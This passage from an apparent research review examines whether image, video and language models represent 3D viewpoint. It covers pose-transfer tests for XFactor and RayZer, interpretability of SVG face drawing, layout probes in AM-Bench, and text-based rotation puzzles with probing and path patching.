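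A model that ignored B and returned the frames from A would produce identical camera paths and get a perfect score. Mitchel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the measure needs to be combined with a check on the pictures. The check they report is based on the overall statistics of large sets of images, so it wouldn't detect this problem, because the frames from A are realistic pictures from the same collection. Looking at examples would reveal it, as would checking automatically that each picture shows the objects in B.

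### A "pose" that means halfway

Mitchel and colleagues tested two earlier models of this type, RayZer and RUST. Neither had public code, so they built their own versions. RayZer's developers confirmed that the RayZer version was faithful, but the RUST version differs somewhat from the original. The table shows results on DL3DV. The reconstruction column measures how well each model redraws frames of the same video, in decibels, where higher is better. The other columns are percentages.

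| Model | Reconstruction | Direction of movement within 20°, read by a probe | Direction of movement within 20°, after transfer | Combined camera score after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XFactor | 23.2 | 96.1 | 87.9 | 57.2 |
| RayZer | 20.3 | 85.0 | 24.4 | 5.9 |
| RUST | 17.7 | 78.6 | 31.8 | 10.8 |

XFactor is Mitchel and colleagues' own model. The combined score also covers rotation and rewards smaller errors, and XFactor's 57.2 is further from perfect than its other scores suggest. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because the score was only 89.4 when they used VGGT to compare a real video with a slightly distorted copy.

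RayZer redraws frames reasonably well and RUST less so, and a probe can usually read the direction of movement from both models' codes. Yet the same codes usually produce the wrong movement in another scene. A proposed explanation is that these models receive several frames of a scene and learn to blend them, so the "pose" actually specifies how to blend those frames.

Suppose a model receives frames of scene A taken at 0 and 40 degrees and has to redraw the frame at 20. The pose encoder can encode this viewpoint as "halfway" between the given frames. In scene B, where the given frames are at 0 and 90 degrees, the same code works for redrawing the frame at 45. Both reconstructions are correct, but when a tester applies the code from A, which should mean 20 degrees, to B, the picture comes out at 45. The model is again blending stored views, which here are the frames it was given.

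A probe can still do well with such a code if the videos in a collection have similar camera paths, because "halfway" then narrows down the camera's position. The transfer test is therefore more informative than a probe about whether a code represents viewpoint.

RayZer's codes have the standard format for a camera position, with three numbers for rotation and three for translation, along with the camera's internal settings. *RayZer* (2025) describes the model as having emerging 3D awareness, and its supplement discusses why the new views are so good when the pose estimates are imperfect. *E-RayZer* (2025) attributes the good views to a mixture of real 3D understanding and interpolation between video frames. The rotation numbers can encode how far a view lies between two frames, such as halfway, instead of a real camera angle. *IRIS* (2026) explains that RayZer's cameras mainly have to be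 compatible with its own renderer, so they need not match positions in the real scene.

### XFactor

Mitchel and colleagues remove the shortcut by giving the renderer only one picture. The pose encoder compares two frames and produces a code, and the renderer has to draw the second frame from the first frame and that code. A code that means "halfway between two pictures" doesn't help, because the renderer has only one picture and so can't blend.

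The pose encoder could still cheat by packing the appearance of the second frame into the code, which has 256 numbers. Ideally, training would use two different scenes with the same camera movement. Since such pairs are hard to find, Mitchel and colleagues make them out of one pair of frames:

1. Divide the picture into quarters and assign two of them at random to version A and the other two to version B.
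2. Apply this division to both frames, and change the colours and sharpness.
3. Have the pose encoder compute a code from the two frames in version A.
4. Have the renderer draw the second frame of version B from the first frame of version B and that code.

If the frames show a turning head, the pose encoder might receive only the left half of the face, while the renderer has to draw the right half. The renderer needs a code for the turn, because a code that contains the left cheek is little help in drawing the other side. In 5 per cent of cases, training uses the whole frames. A second training stage then teaches the model to use several frames of a scene.

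The DL3DV results also hold on the other collections. On CO3Dv2, the combined camera score was 31.2 for XFactor, 2.7 for RayZer and 5.4 for RUST. Rotation accuracy alone is less useful. In a separate experiment, Mitchel and colleagues trained a pose encoder by a standard method that involves no drawing. A probe on its codes never predicted the direction of movement to within 20 degrees on DL3DV, but it predicted the rotation correctly 90 per cent of the time, presumably because the camera seldom turned much between the two frames.

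That experiment also suggests that learning to render a view matters for learning a viewpoint code. Another method without rendering did almost as badly, with a combined score of 2.3, while the encoder trained with a renderer scored 61.2.

To find out which parts of the design matter, they trained several versions of the simpler model that compares two frames. These are the combined camera scores on DL3DV:

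| Version | After transfer | Read by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| One picture for the renderer, with masks (XFactor) | 44.8 | 61.2 |
| One picture, no masks, code of only 16 numbers | 41.4 | 51.9 |
| One picture, no masks | 39.4 | 51.2 |
| One picture, no masks, rotation-and-translation format | 26.4 | 56.3 |
| Extra picture for the renderer, with masks | 25.1 | 47.4 |
| Extra picture for the renderer and the pose encoder, with masks | 6.3 | 58.1 |

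The number of pictures affects transfer more than the masks do. A model without masks still transfers fairly well if its renderer receives a single picture. Transfer almost disappears in the version that has masks but gives both parts an extra picture, although that version has the second-highest probe score in the table.

The rotation-and-translation format also lowers the score, from 39.4 to 26.4 in the fair comparison, which is with the other version that has one picture, no masks and no limit on the code. On MVImgNet, a collection of object videos, the score falls from 47.0 to 28.4, while on the remaining two collections it drops by under 2 points. On DL3DV, the format makes the code easier for a probe to read but less useful in another scene, so a code can look geometric without transferring well.

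*RayDer* (Prestel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) qualifies these findings. The model builds on RayZer's design, and none of the listed changes drops the rotation-and-translation format. The researchers found that when the model received many frames, its poses mostly encoded how far into the video each frame came. They fixed this by having the model render views from one frame, then from two, and so on, in random order. RayDer then matched XFactor's transfer accuracy for the direction of movement at the two looser tolerances (83 and 90 per cent), but scored lower at the strictest (44 against 55 per cent).

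So neither the format nor the use of several frames rules out transfer, as long as training includes cases where blending doesn't work. With more data and larger versions of RayDer, probe and transfer errors both fell. Prestel and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger versions learn better geometry rather than better shortcuts. The drop in transfer errors is stronger evidence for this than the drop in probe errors, because a probe can do well on a code that fails to transfer.

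Transfer doesn't require a complete model of the scene's shape. XFactor's pictures become blurred or warped when the new viewpoint is far from the ones it received, and True Pose Similarity doesn't directly check whether the frames fit one solid scene. COLMAP, software that finds camera positions by matching points between pictures, provides a partial check. It could process 59 per cent of XFactor's transferred DL3DV videos and 16 per cent of RayZer's. It could process only 52 per cent of slightly distorted real videos, so a single failure is weak evidence that the frames are inconsistent, but the gap between the two models suggests that RayZer's transferred frames often don't fit together.

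### A transfer test for faces

Mitchel and colleagues tested scenes and objects, not faces, but the same idea applies to heads. A tester would extract the code for a 30-degree turn from two pictures of head A, then apply it to one picture of head B. The result should show head B turned by 30 degrees.

Using heads of different shapes makes the test harder. If the nose reaches 1.2 on the toy head A and 1.4 on head B, the turn should move the tip to 0.6 on A and 0.7 on B. A code that stored "move the nose by 0.6" would work for A but put B's nose in the wrong place.

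The heads should also start from different angles. If head A turns from 0 to 30 degrees and head B starts at 20, the same turn should bring B to 50 degrees, with its toy nose at 0.92. A code that meant "draw a 30-degree view" would instead put B at 30 degrees, with its nose at 0.6. Different starting angles therefore distinguish a code for a turn, which XFactor's pose encoder extracts from two frames, from a label for a familiar view. Either could be part of a three-dimensional representation, but a label might also select a stored picture.

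A face-recognition network can check that the result still looks like B, which would catch a model that returns head A. The background matters, as it did in Majid and colleagues' tests, because XFactor's code describes how the camera moves. If the head turns in front of a still background, the code has to describe the head's movement separately. RayDer has an extra code for things that change during a video, and a turning head might well end up there instead of in the pose. A fair test would therefore start with videos in which the person keeps still and the camera moves.

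The last step is to apply the turn to an unfamiliar object, such as the cube with a peg, a ring and a flag. Suppose the cube reaches 1 unit from its centre in each direction and the peg's tip is at a depth of 1.5. After a 30-degree turn to the right:

- the peg's tip moves from 0 to 0.75;
- the flag, on the back left corner, moves the other way, from −1 to −1.37;
- the ring on the right-hand face disappears behind the cube, and the bare left-hand face comes into view.

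A code that had only learned how eyes and noses move would have no way to produce this.

In Ding's rendered scenes with two spheres, the model encoded camera direction along the same pair of directions in its activations for every scene, even when the lighting, colours, floor or shapes changed. With scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own directions. If heads are similar enough to share a code, as the simple shapes did, a turn could transfer from one face to another. A cube with a flag on it might still need a different code, in which case the turn may not transfer to it.

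## Faces drawn in code by language models

A language model that draws in SVG produces only text, not the pixels that image and video models work with. If it was trained only on text, it has never processed an image. There is much less evidence about what these language models represent than there is for image and video models, and almost all of it concerns two-dimensional layouts.

### Four lines of code

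Four lines of SVG are enough to draw the toy head from the front:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="gold"/>
<circle cx="36" cy="38" r="4"/>
<circle cx="64" cy="38" r="4"/>
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="3" fill="brown"/>
```

The canvas is 100 units square, and one unit on the toy head takes up 40 units on the page. The first line draws the head as a disc, the next two draw the eyes, and the last draws the tip of the nose. In each line, cx is the distance from the left edge, cy is the distance from the top, and r is the radius. (A complete file also needs an opening and a closing tag.)

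Turning this head changes very little of the code. If the head is a ball, its outline stays the same, and so do all the heights. Only the features' cx values change:

| Feature | Front | 45° to the right | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye that starts on the left | 36 | 64 | 84 |
| Eye that starts on the right | 64 | 84 | hidden |
| Tip of the nose | 50 | 84 | 98 |

A correct 45-degree view therefore differs from the front view in only three numbers. A tester can read these positions directly from the code, without another network to find the nose in a picture.

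A language model, though, receives the numbers as text. *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* (2026) points out that standard language models split a coordinate such as 100 into separate digits, so nothing in the input shows that 100 is close to 99. The model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using earlier pieces. When the model reads the code for the first eye, it can use the outline of the head, but not the other eye or the nose, which come later in the code.

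The model also writes in this order. To draw the 45-degree view, it has to write the 6 in 64 before anything about the nose. If the eyes and nose fit one turned head, the activations may have already contained something like the angle when the model wrote the first eye, or the model may have fitted each later feature to the earlier ones.

### Features for eyes, mouths and noses

Tarng and colleagues examined what Claude models compute when they read code like this. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down one layer's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The faces were in SVG and in ASCII art, which makes pictures out of ordinary characters. They removed any comments that named the parts.

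In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to eyes drawn in SVG and in ASCII, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. In Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, mouths and noses responded to both an SVG dog and an ASCII face. These features therefore do not depend on particular strings of code.

These features depend on context, since a small black circle could be anything. The eye feature responded to an SVG circle only after an earlier circle had established the face, and to ASCII eyes only after the top two lines of the head. The response disappeared when Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, because the model reads in order and the first line alone doesn't show that a face will follow.

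Rearranging the code for the dog is more informative. The mouth feature originally responded most to one of the curves that form the mouth. Tarng and colleagues moved these curves away from the eyes in the code, one to the top of the file and the other to the bottom. The feature then responded most to the dog's red collar, although every shape was still in the same place on the canvas. The curve at the bottom came after the rest of the dog, so a lack of context doesn't explain why the feature responded more to the collar than to that curve. The feature seems to depend partly on which shapes are close together in the code. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature responded to the nose until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code.

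Tarng and colleagues also tested whether adjusting features could change a drawing. They gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant) the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar one. Weakening a smile feature produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Strengthening a cat feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that make the model likely to write about a concept worked better for steering than features that respond when the model reads about it.

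These are selected examples from work that Anthropic describes as preliminary, and Tarng and colleagues give no success rate. The examples are still good evidence that the models connect the idea of a smile to the numbers in the code that draws one. But Tarng and colleagues did not vary the viewpoint, and they leave open whether the model pictures an image before drawing it. A system that draws a profile by selecting parts from a list would also need features for eyes and noses.

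Steering could test whether a model turns a face in three dimensions or only averages the front view and the profile. Suppose a researcher found a feature for profiles and strengthened it until the nose in the four-line face moved from 50 to 74. A 30-degree turn would put the nose at 74 and the eyes at 55 and 79. Averaging the two views would also put the nose at 74, but it would put the eyes at 60 and 74, which is much too close together. A smile doesn't allow this test because averaging a smile and a frown gives a straight mouth, which is a reasonable expression.

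*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of complete evidence for a simpler quantity, the number of characters on a line. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking the character count and comparing it with the width. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). The counts and the line widths each lie along a curve in the activations, and parts of the network rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the line is nearly full. Replacing the activations for the current count with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

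That study found a code, a computation that uses it, and an intervention with the predicted effect. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have found even a viewpoint code in a language model's activations as it draws. Interpretability work on viewpoint in these models has used text puzzles instead.

### Copying a layout and choosing one

*Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), reports that text-only models drew strawberries and arcades from different angles when asked repeatedly. The researchers saw this as a hint of mental imagery. The evidence is weak, because the drawings could have come from different remembered examples and didn't have to show the same strawberry. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check what the models might have copied.

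In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) separated the ability to write drawing code from the ability to arrange a picture. They used their benchmark, AM-Bench, to test eight open models with 8 to 34 billion weights, all trained only on text and code. The models wrote short programs that drew on a 24-by-24 grid, using six commands to fill the canvas and draw cells, rectangles, circles, lines and polygons.

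In the copying task, the prompt described every shape in full. For example, it would give the centre, radius and colour of a red circle but never call it a sun, so the model couldn't rely on a familiar drawing. The score for each shape is the area it shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A 10 by 10 square shifted 2 cells to one side shares 80 cells with the correct square, and the two cover 120 in total, so it scores 0.67.

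All eight models had a median score of 1.0, whereas shapes placed at random averaged 0.072. The 145 test pictures came from drawings that models had already produced, which might have made them easy to copy. Nedungadi and colleagues therefore built 100 harder pictures, with up to 16 shapes each, and the two models they tested on them scored no lower.

In the layout task, the prompt described a subject, such as a sitting cat, and the model decided where everything went. Two models that can read images judged the drawings, scoring each from 0 to 5. The table gives the first judge's scores. The last column shows how these scores changed when the drawing models wrote SVG instead of using the six commands.

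| Model | Copying, mean overlap | Layout, out of 5 | Change with SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | +0.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | +0.76 |

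The second judge gave marks about 0.9 higher but ranked the models in the same order. Two people also compared 350 pairs of drawings. In the 74 pairs where they agreed on a winner and the first judge's marks differed, that judge gave the winner the higher mark 61 times.

A model can draw a circle accurately at coordinates given in the prompt but place it badly when the prompt gives none. If a model draws a turned head with the nose in the wrong place, the cause could therefore be a poor choice of position or a coding error. A tester can check by stating the correct coordinates in the prompt. If the model then draws the face correctly, the original mistake was in choosing the positions.

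Switching to SVG raised the marks by 0.37 on average, even after Nedungadi and colleagues reduced the SVG pictures to the same 24 by 24 grid. They suggest that the models benefit from the SVG in their training data, which can't have included the six invented commands. That is plausible, but SVG also has curves, ellipses and repeating patterns that the invented commands lack. The models with the lowest marks gained most, so the original gap between models is partly due to differences in how well they handle an unfamiliar interface.

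If familiarity explains the gain, testing heads only in SVG would overstate how much a model can work out for itself. A model that internally represents the head's turn should be able to use that representation with either SVG or invented commands, whereas remembered SVG coordinates would be less useful with the invented ones.

### A plan before the first line

Nedungadi and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain a layout before the model writes any code. They recorded the activations for each of 145 prompts, divided the canvas into 36 squares, and calculated how often the model's repeated drawings covered each square. A linear probe then predicted these 36 frequencies from the activations.

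Much of the layout can be guessed from the prompt alone, since a house on a hill will probably be above the middle of the hill. The baseline was therefore a similar probe that received only the words in the prompt. For all eight models, the activations predicted the layout better than the words did, with an average gain of 0.164 in R², the share of the variation explained. Matching the activations to the wrong prompts reduced R² to about zero.

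Nedungadi and colleagues then split each layout from two models into a shared part and a specific part. The shared part is the average layout of the other seven models for the same prompt, and the specific part is what remains after subtracting that average.

| Model and target | R² from the prompt's words | R² from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B, whole layout | 0.121 | 0.318 |
| GLM-4 32B, shared part | 0.289 | 0.550 |
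| GLM-4 32B, specific part | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 27B, whole layout | 0.085 | 0.306 |
| Gemma 2 27B, shared part | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Gemma 2 27B, specific part | −0.029 | −0.005 |

The probe can recover the part of the layout that also appears in other models' drawings. For a face, this might be two dark spots in the upper half and a wide shape below them. It can't recover how this model's faces differ from other models' faces, such as unusually high eyes. Random variation between drawings doesn't explain the failure, because these differences were consistent enough that a perfect probe could have reached about 0.88 for GLM-4 and 0.94 for Gemma 2.

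Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models start with a generic plan and settle the particular layout as they draw. However, the probe could only have found what a model tends to draw, not which drawing will follow on a given attempt. The same prompt always produces the same activations, but the drawings differ because the model selects each piece of text partly at random. A particular plan might form during the first few lines of code.

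A generic plan also provides little evidence about three-dimensional structure. For a face in profile, most models would presumably choose the stock layout, which a model can recall without connecting it to the front of any head. A more informative test would give the model the front view of an unusual head, then check whether the head's 45-degree view can be predicted from the activations before drawing starts.

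### Moving a shape in a half-finished drawing

In a second experiment, Nedungadi and colleagues tested how models respond to the positions of shapes already in the code. They took programs that GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B had written and cut them off after the first drawing command. They then added the model's own second command, either unchanged or with new coordinates that put the shape in an empty part of the original drawing, and had the model continue the program.

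The clearest results come from drawings that were already complete after the second command. With that command unchanged, GLM-4 drew something more in 43.8 per cent of cases. Moving the shape raised this to 84.6 per cent, and raised the figure for Gemma 2 from 2.5 to 41.2 per cent. The typical move was 9 cells. Moves of only 4 cells produced much smaller increases, about 8 percentage points for GLM-4 and 16 for Gemma 2.

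The two versions of the command differed only in a few digits, so the models must have responded to the shape's position rather than just counting commands or following a familiar pattern of code.

The implications for plans are less clear. Nedungadi and colleagues see the result as evidence that models build a drawing step by step from the geometry in the code, rather than simply carrying out a fixed plan. But they also expected a model with a plan to treat a displaced shape as an error and correct it, which it could do by drawing more. Whether the model filled the gap left by the shape is a better clue. Gemma 2 did this more often after the move, but GLM-4 did not, and in the completed drawings GLM-4 did it less often. The result fits a loose plan that the model revises at least as well as it fits having no plan.

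The researchers changed the text, not the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the layout the probe found affects the drawing. Everything in the experiment is also two-dimensional, so no hidden surfaces come into view.

The same method could test whether a model can draw a turned head. The tester would give the model the front view of the toy head and ask for the same head turned to the right, without naming an angle. The tester would supply the outline and nose of the new drawing, and the model would add the eyes. With the nose at 74, the only turn that fits is 30 degrees, so the eyes belong at 55 and 79. With the nose at 84, they belong at 64 and 84. A model that combined shape with viewpoint would move both eyes when the tester changed only the nose's position.

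### Rooms drawn from several sides

The models in AM-Bench are small and old by the standards of late 2026. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model from OpenAI. When it drew with JavaScript commands without seeing its pictures, they met 83.0 per cent of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 85.6 per cent when it could look at them between steps. Not seeing the pictures therefore made it only slightly worse at including the right things. Realistic bodies and spaces were harder for it, and its SVG drawings won only 19 per cent of comparisons on anatomy and 23 per cent on perspective against GPT-Image-1, an image generator from 2025.

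In one experiment, a language model produced a picture one pixel at a time. Each request named a subject and a position on a canvas of 128 by 128 pixels, and the model answered with a colour. Every request was a separate conversation, so no answer could depend on another. The 16,384 answers for the *Mona Lisa* formed a light oval face with dark hair around it, a dark body and a paler patch near the hands, but the facial features were not recognisable.

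This shows that the model can produce a coarse layout without earlier drawing code to build on. As with the AM-Bench probe, there is little detail. The *Mona Lisa* is one of the most familiar pictures in the world, so this is a good demonstration of recall, but it doesn't test whether the model could draw her with her head turned.

The experiment closest to a viewpoint test used 30 rooms. For each room, the model received a list of 7 to 14 pieces of furniture, chose where to put them, and drew the view from the middle of the room in SVG. It then made six quarter- or half-turns, drew the wall it faced after each one, and finished with a floor plan. Zhou and colleagues removed different parts of the earlier conversation to find out what the consistency depended on. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

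| What the model could still read | Same furniture on returning to a wall | Right wall according to the floor plan | Same left-to-right order as the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its earlier drawings | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| The furniture list, but no drawings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Neither drawings nor list | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| A new conversation for each view, with the list and turns | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
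| Chance | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The new conversations show that the furniture list alone doesn't determine the arrangement. In the other conditions, the model kept to an arrangement it had chosen itself, even after its drawings had disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues interpret this as behavioural support for a shared internal representation of the scene. They acknowledge, however, that the model's hidden reasoning stayed in the conversation. A note in that reasoning such as "bed and lamp on the north wall" would be enough for the model to draw the same furniture again and put it on the correct side of the plan. The turns were also all multiples of 90 degrees, so four flat pictures, one for each wall, would cover every view. The model never had to draw a corner with furniture on both sides.

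The left-to-right order is the part of the test that depends most on geometry. On a plan with north at the top, west is on the left, but someone facing the south wall has west on their right, so the order on that wall reverses between the view and the plan. The order scores are well above chance but lower than the wall scores, especially without the drawings. A breakdown by wall would show whether this reversal causes the errors.

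### Comparing a model's 3D sketch with its flat drawing

A tester could also ask a language model for a head's three-dimensional coordinates, project them with ordinary software, and compare the result with the model's flat drawing of the head from the same angle. The two requests should be in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy the coordinates. The model should also make the flat drawing without writing out its reasoning, because it could use that reasoning to work through the trigonometry.

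Mistakes would be especially useful here. Suppose the model gives the toy nose a depth of 1.0 instead of 1.2. Projecting its coordinates then puts the tip at 78 on the page in the 45-degree view and at 90 in profile. If the flat drawings also have the tip at 78 and 90, the coordinates and the drawings probably come from the same faulty shape. If the drawings have it at 84 and 98, the model drew those views from some other source, such as remembered profiles. If the model gives good coordinates but a poor flat drawing, it can describe the shape but fails to project it or to write down the result.

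Language models can do the first half of this test. In *3DrawAgent* (Xiao, Xiao et al., 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew objects as curves in space, with their weights unchanged. The model writes each curve as text, giving three coordinates for each of four control points. The prompt explains the axes and includes a car as an example. Other software then projects the curves into 16 views.

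The models compared their own sketches to improve them. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, scored how well the 16 views fitted the description. A language model then explained why one sketch was better than another, and its advice went into later prompts. On a set of everyday objects, the score rose from 0.574 to 0.664 after two rounds, then fell to 0.643. When the pairs were ranked at random, the score rose almost as much in the first round, to 0.642, but fell to 0.560 in the second. So the first-round improvement may have come from adding any written advice to the prompts.

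One lesson was to avoid sketches that collapse into a plane, which suggests that some early attempts were nearly flat. Even the finished sketches sometimes had legs that didn't reach the seat or parts that floated in the air. Still, 30 volunteers who watched the sketches rotate gave these 47 per cent of their votes, against 37 and 17 per cent for two specialised methods.

These results show that language models can write down a rough solid shape for many objects. The renderer did all the projection, and Xiao and colleagues didn't compare the sketches with flat drawings by the same models. Hayashi and Hirata's experiment with cube stacks is a reason not to assume that a model that can write down a shape can also work out how it looks from a given viewpoint. GPT-5.2 had a 3D tool that rotated the stacks, but it still couldn't use the tool to match one stack to another.

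Zhou and colleagues made a cruder version of the comparison. They had GPT-6 Astra draw the same prompts with flat drawing tools and as 3D scenes in Blender, a graphics program, then shrank each picture to a 16 by 16 grid of light and dark and correlated the grids. Drawings from two different flat tools correlated at 0.60, but Blender scenes and flat drawings correlated at only 0.34. The model could choose a different camera position and lighting each time, so the lower correlation doesn't show that it has separate shapes for the two formats. A proper comparison would fix the camera and measure the positions of named points.

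Researchers can also train a language model on matching views. *DrawingsDreamer* (2026) represents a solid object as front, right, top and isometric drawings in one sequence of text. For the toy head, the front view gives each point's x and y, and the top view gives its x and z, so a model could produce the side view by copying heights from the front view and depths from the top view. A test of whether the activations hold the shape would therefore need to put each view in a separate conversation.

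In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) modified a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to represent each object with five numbers for its position, rotation and size, and another 32 for its shape. Training rewards the model for keeping the 32 shape numbers unchanged when an object moves or turns. The model then answers questions about the scene without access to the earlier text, so it has to rely on these numbers. A three-dimensional representation requires this separation of shape from viewpoint, but here the researchers designed it.

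Magnan and Kozlowski's paper assumes that ordinary language models have no internal mechanism for continuous space. AM-Bench and the work on line breaks suggest that this is too strong, since ordinary models do encode some positions. Magnan and Kozlowski's results also depend on what the language model had already learned. They taught it shapes for 2,840 nouns, using about 50 basic outlines. It then produced suitable outlines for words left out of that training, such as "croissant" and "umbrella", by blending the outlines of nouns with similar internal representations. All the objects are flat, so turning one on the page never hides any part of it. The shape code would also have to include depth to show a croissant or a head turned to the side.

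## Turning and position in language models that work from text

Researchers have used text puzzles to study whether language models keep track of which way a viewer is facing and where things are. These puzzles avoid one of the main problems with judging drawings, because a model that only has to name an object can't fail by placing shapes clumsily.

### A viewer turning on the spot

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, tested language models and vision-language models on turns described entirely in text. Their benchmark, VRUBench, has 19,591 puzzles. Each puzzle places the model in a room, describes what it sees there, and lists two to five turns. The text names the object in view after every turn except the last, and the model has to name the final one. If the viewer hasn't faced that way before, the right answer is "unknown".

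This is one of the four-turn puzzles, with the headings added in degrees clockwise from the start:

| Action | Heading | Object in view |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | plate |
| Left 90° | 270° | faucet |
| Right 180° | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 360° | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 90° | 0° | ? |

The viewer is back at the starting direction, so the answer is the plate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, answered "unknown".

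The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. Unless otherwise noted, the models had to answer immediately. The first row shows the calculated score for always answering "unknown", assuming every combination of direction and angle is equally likely.

| Who answered | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 48 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 35 |
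| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 38.2 | 40.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 72.0 | 52.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.3 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning first | 97.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Yang and colleagues mainly conclude that models do poorly on a task that people find easy. This is true of most of the models they tested, particularly when they had to answer immediately. But Qwen3-VL-32B came close to a perfect score when it could reason in writing, and its score hardly fell as the number of turns increased. Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning may have fallen simply because the researchers cut off the reasoning at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), and longer puzzles need more of it. All these models date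 from 2025 or earlier.

The scores for immediate answers are even less impressive than they look. Of the ten possible turns, four leave the heading unchanged and two lead to each of the other three headings. The chance that the last of n turns reaches a new heading is therefore 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the first row of the table. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores are within 5 points of this row at every length, so it may be doing little more than answering "unknown".

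The vision-trained Qwen3-VL-8B beat its text-only counterpart, Qwen3-8B, by 18 points, although neither received any pictures during the test. Yang and colleagues infer that training on pictures helps with spatial tasks in text. Four of their five matched pairs fit this inference. In the fifth, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its vision-trained counterpart, at 72.8 per cent against 59.8. The two models in a pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

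Human scores also depend heavily on the puzzle. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 per cent of simple questions about objects but only about 23 per cent of questions about viewpoint. People in a pilot study scored zero on the viewpoint questions in every language, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of holding a written scene in memory. Guessing would normally get a few answers right, so strict scoring or an unusually hard selection of questions probably also contributed.

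### Reading the heading from the activations

Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the line break after each turn. In most layers, the probes identified the direction and angle of the latest turn with more than 99 per cent accuracy. This is unsurprising, because both appear in the text just before the line break.

The viewer's absolute heading is more interesting, since the model usually has to work it out from several turns. The probes read it much less accurately, though they did better with vision-trained models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy rose until about layer 20 and then fell. These results include some easy cases, because the heading after the first turn depends only on that turn.

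*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more negative result for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to answer multiple-choice puzzles that included rotations, reflections and changes of viewpoint, without written reasoning. It scored between 23 and 28 per cent, near chance. Linear probes could hardly recover orientation, with an R² of about zero. They did better on position, with an R² of about 0.37 for where one object was relative to another and 0.40 for coordinates after a series of moves. In the instruction-tuned model, these signals peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the final ones.

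The two studies may be compatible. A network that gets a puzzle wrong may never have computed the correct heading, so An and colleagues' probe may have had nothing to find.

### Which parts of the network choose the answer

To find out what happens after layer 20, Yang and colleagues used path patching to test whether particular attention heads affect the output. An attention head is a small unit within a layer that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position.

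1. Run the model on a puzzle and record the activations.
2. Reverse the direction of the last turn, run the model again and record those activations too. In the example above, turning right instead of left leads to a heading of 180°, so the correct answer changes from "plate" to "unknown".
3. Return to the original puzzle and replace the output of one attention head with its output from the altered puzzle. Hold the other heads at their original values.
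4. Measure how far this moves the model's preference from the original answer towards the altered one.

Suppose the model's score for "plate" is 4 points higher than its score for "unknown" on the original puzzle and 2 points lower on the altered one. If replacing one head's output reduces the lead from 4 points to 2.5, the head accounts for (2.5 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.25 of the change.

Only a few of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 784 heads had much effect, and most of these were in layers 21 to 28. Disabling them sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not. Among these heads, Yang and colleagues found one in layer 22 that attended to all the possible answers, and others in layers 23 and 26 that concentrated on the answer the model eventually gave.

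A head in layer 27 attended strongly to the word "unknown". This attention disappeared when the instructions used an unrelated word for puzzles without an answer, but returned when they used the Chinese translation of "unknown". The model answered "unknown" 65.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice the correct share of about 35 per cent calculated above. Disabling the head reduced this to 40.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that training models to admit uncertainty created this head, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

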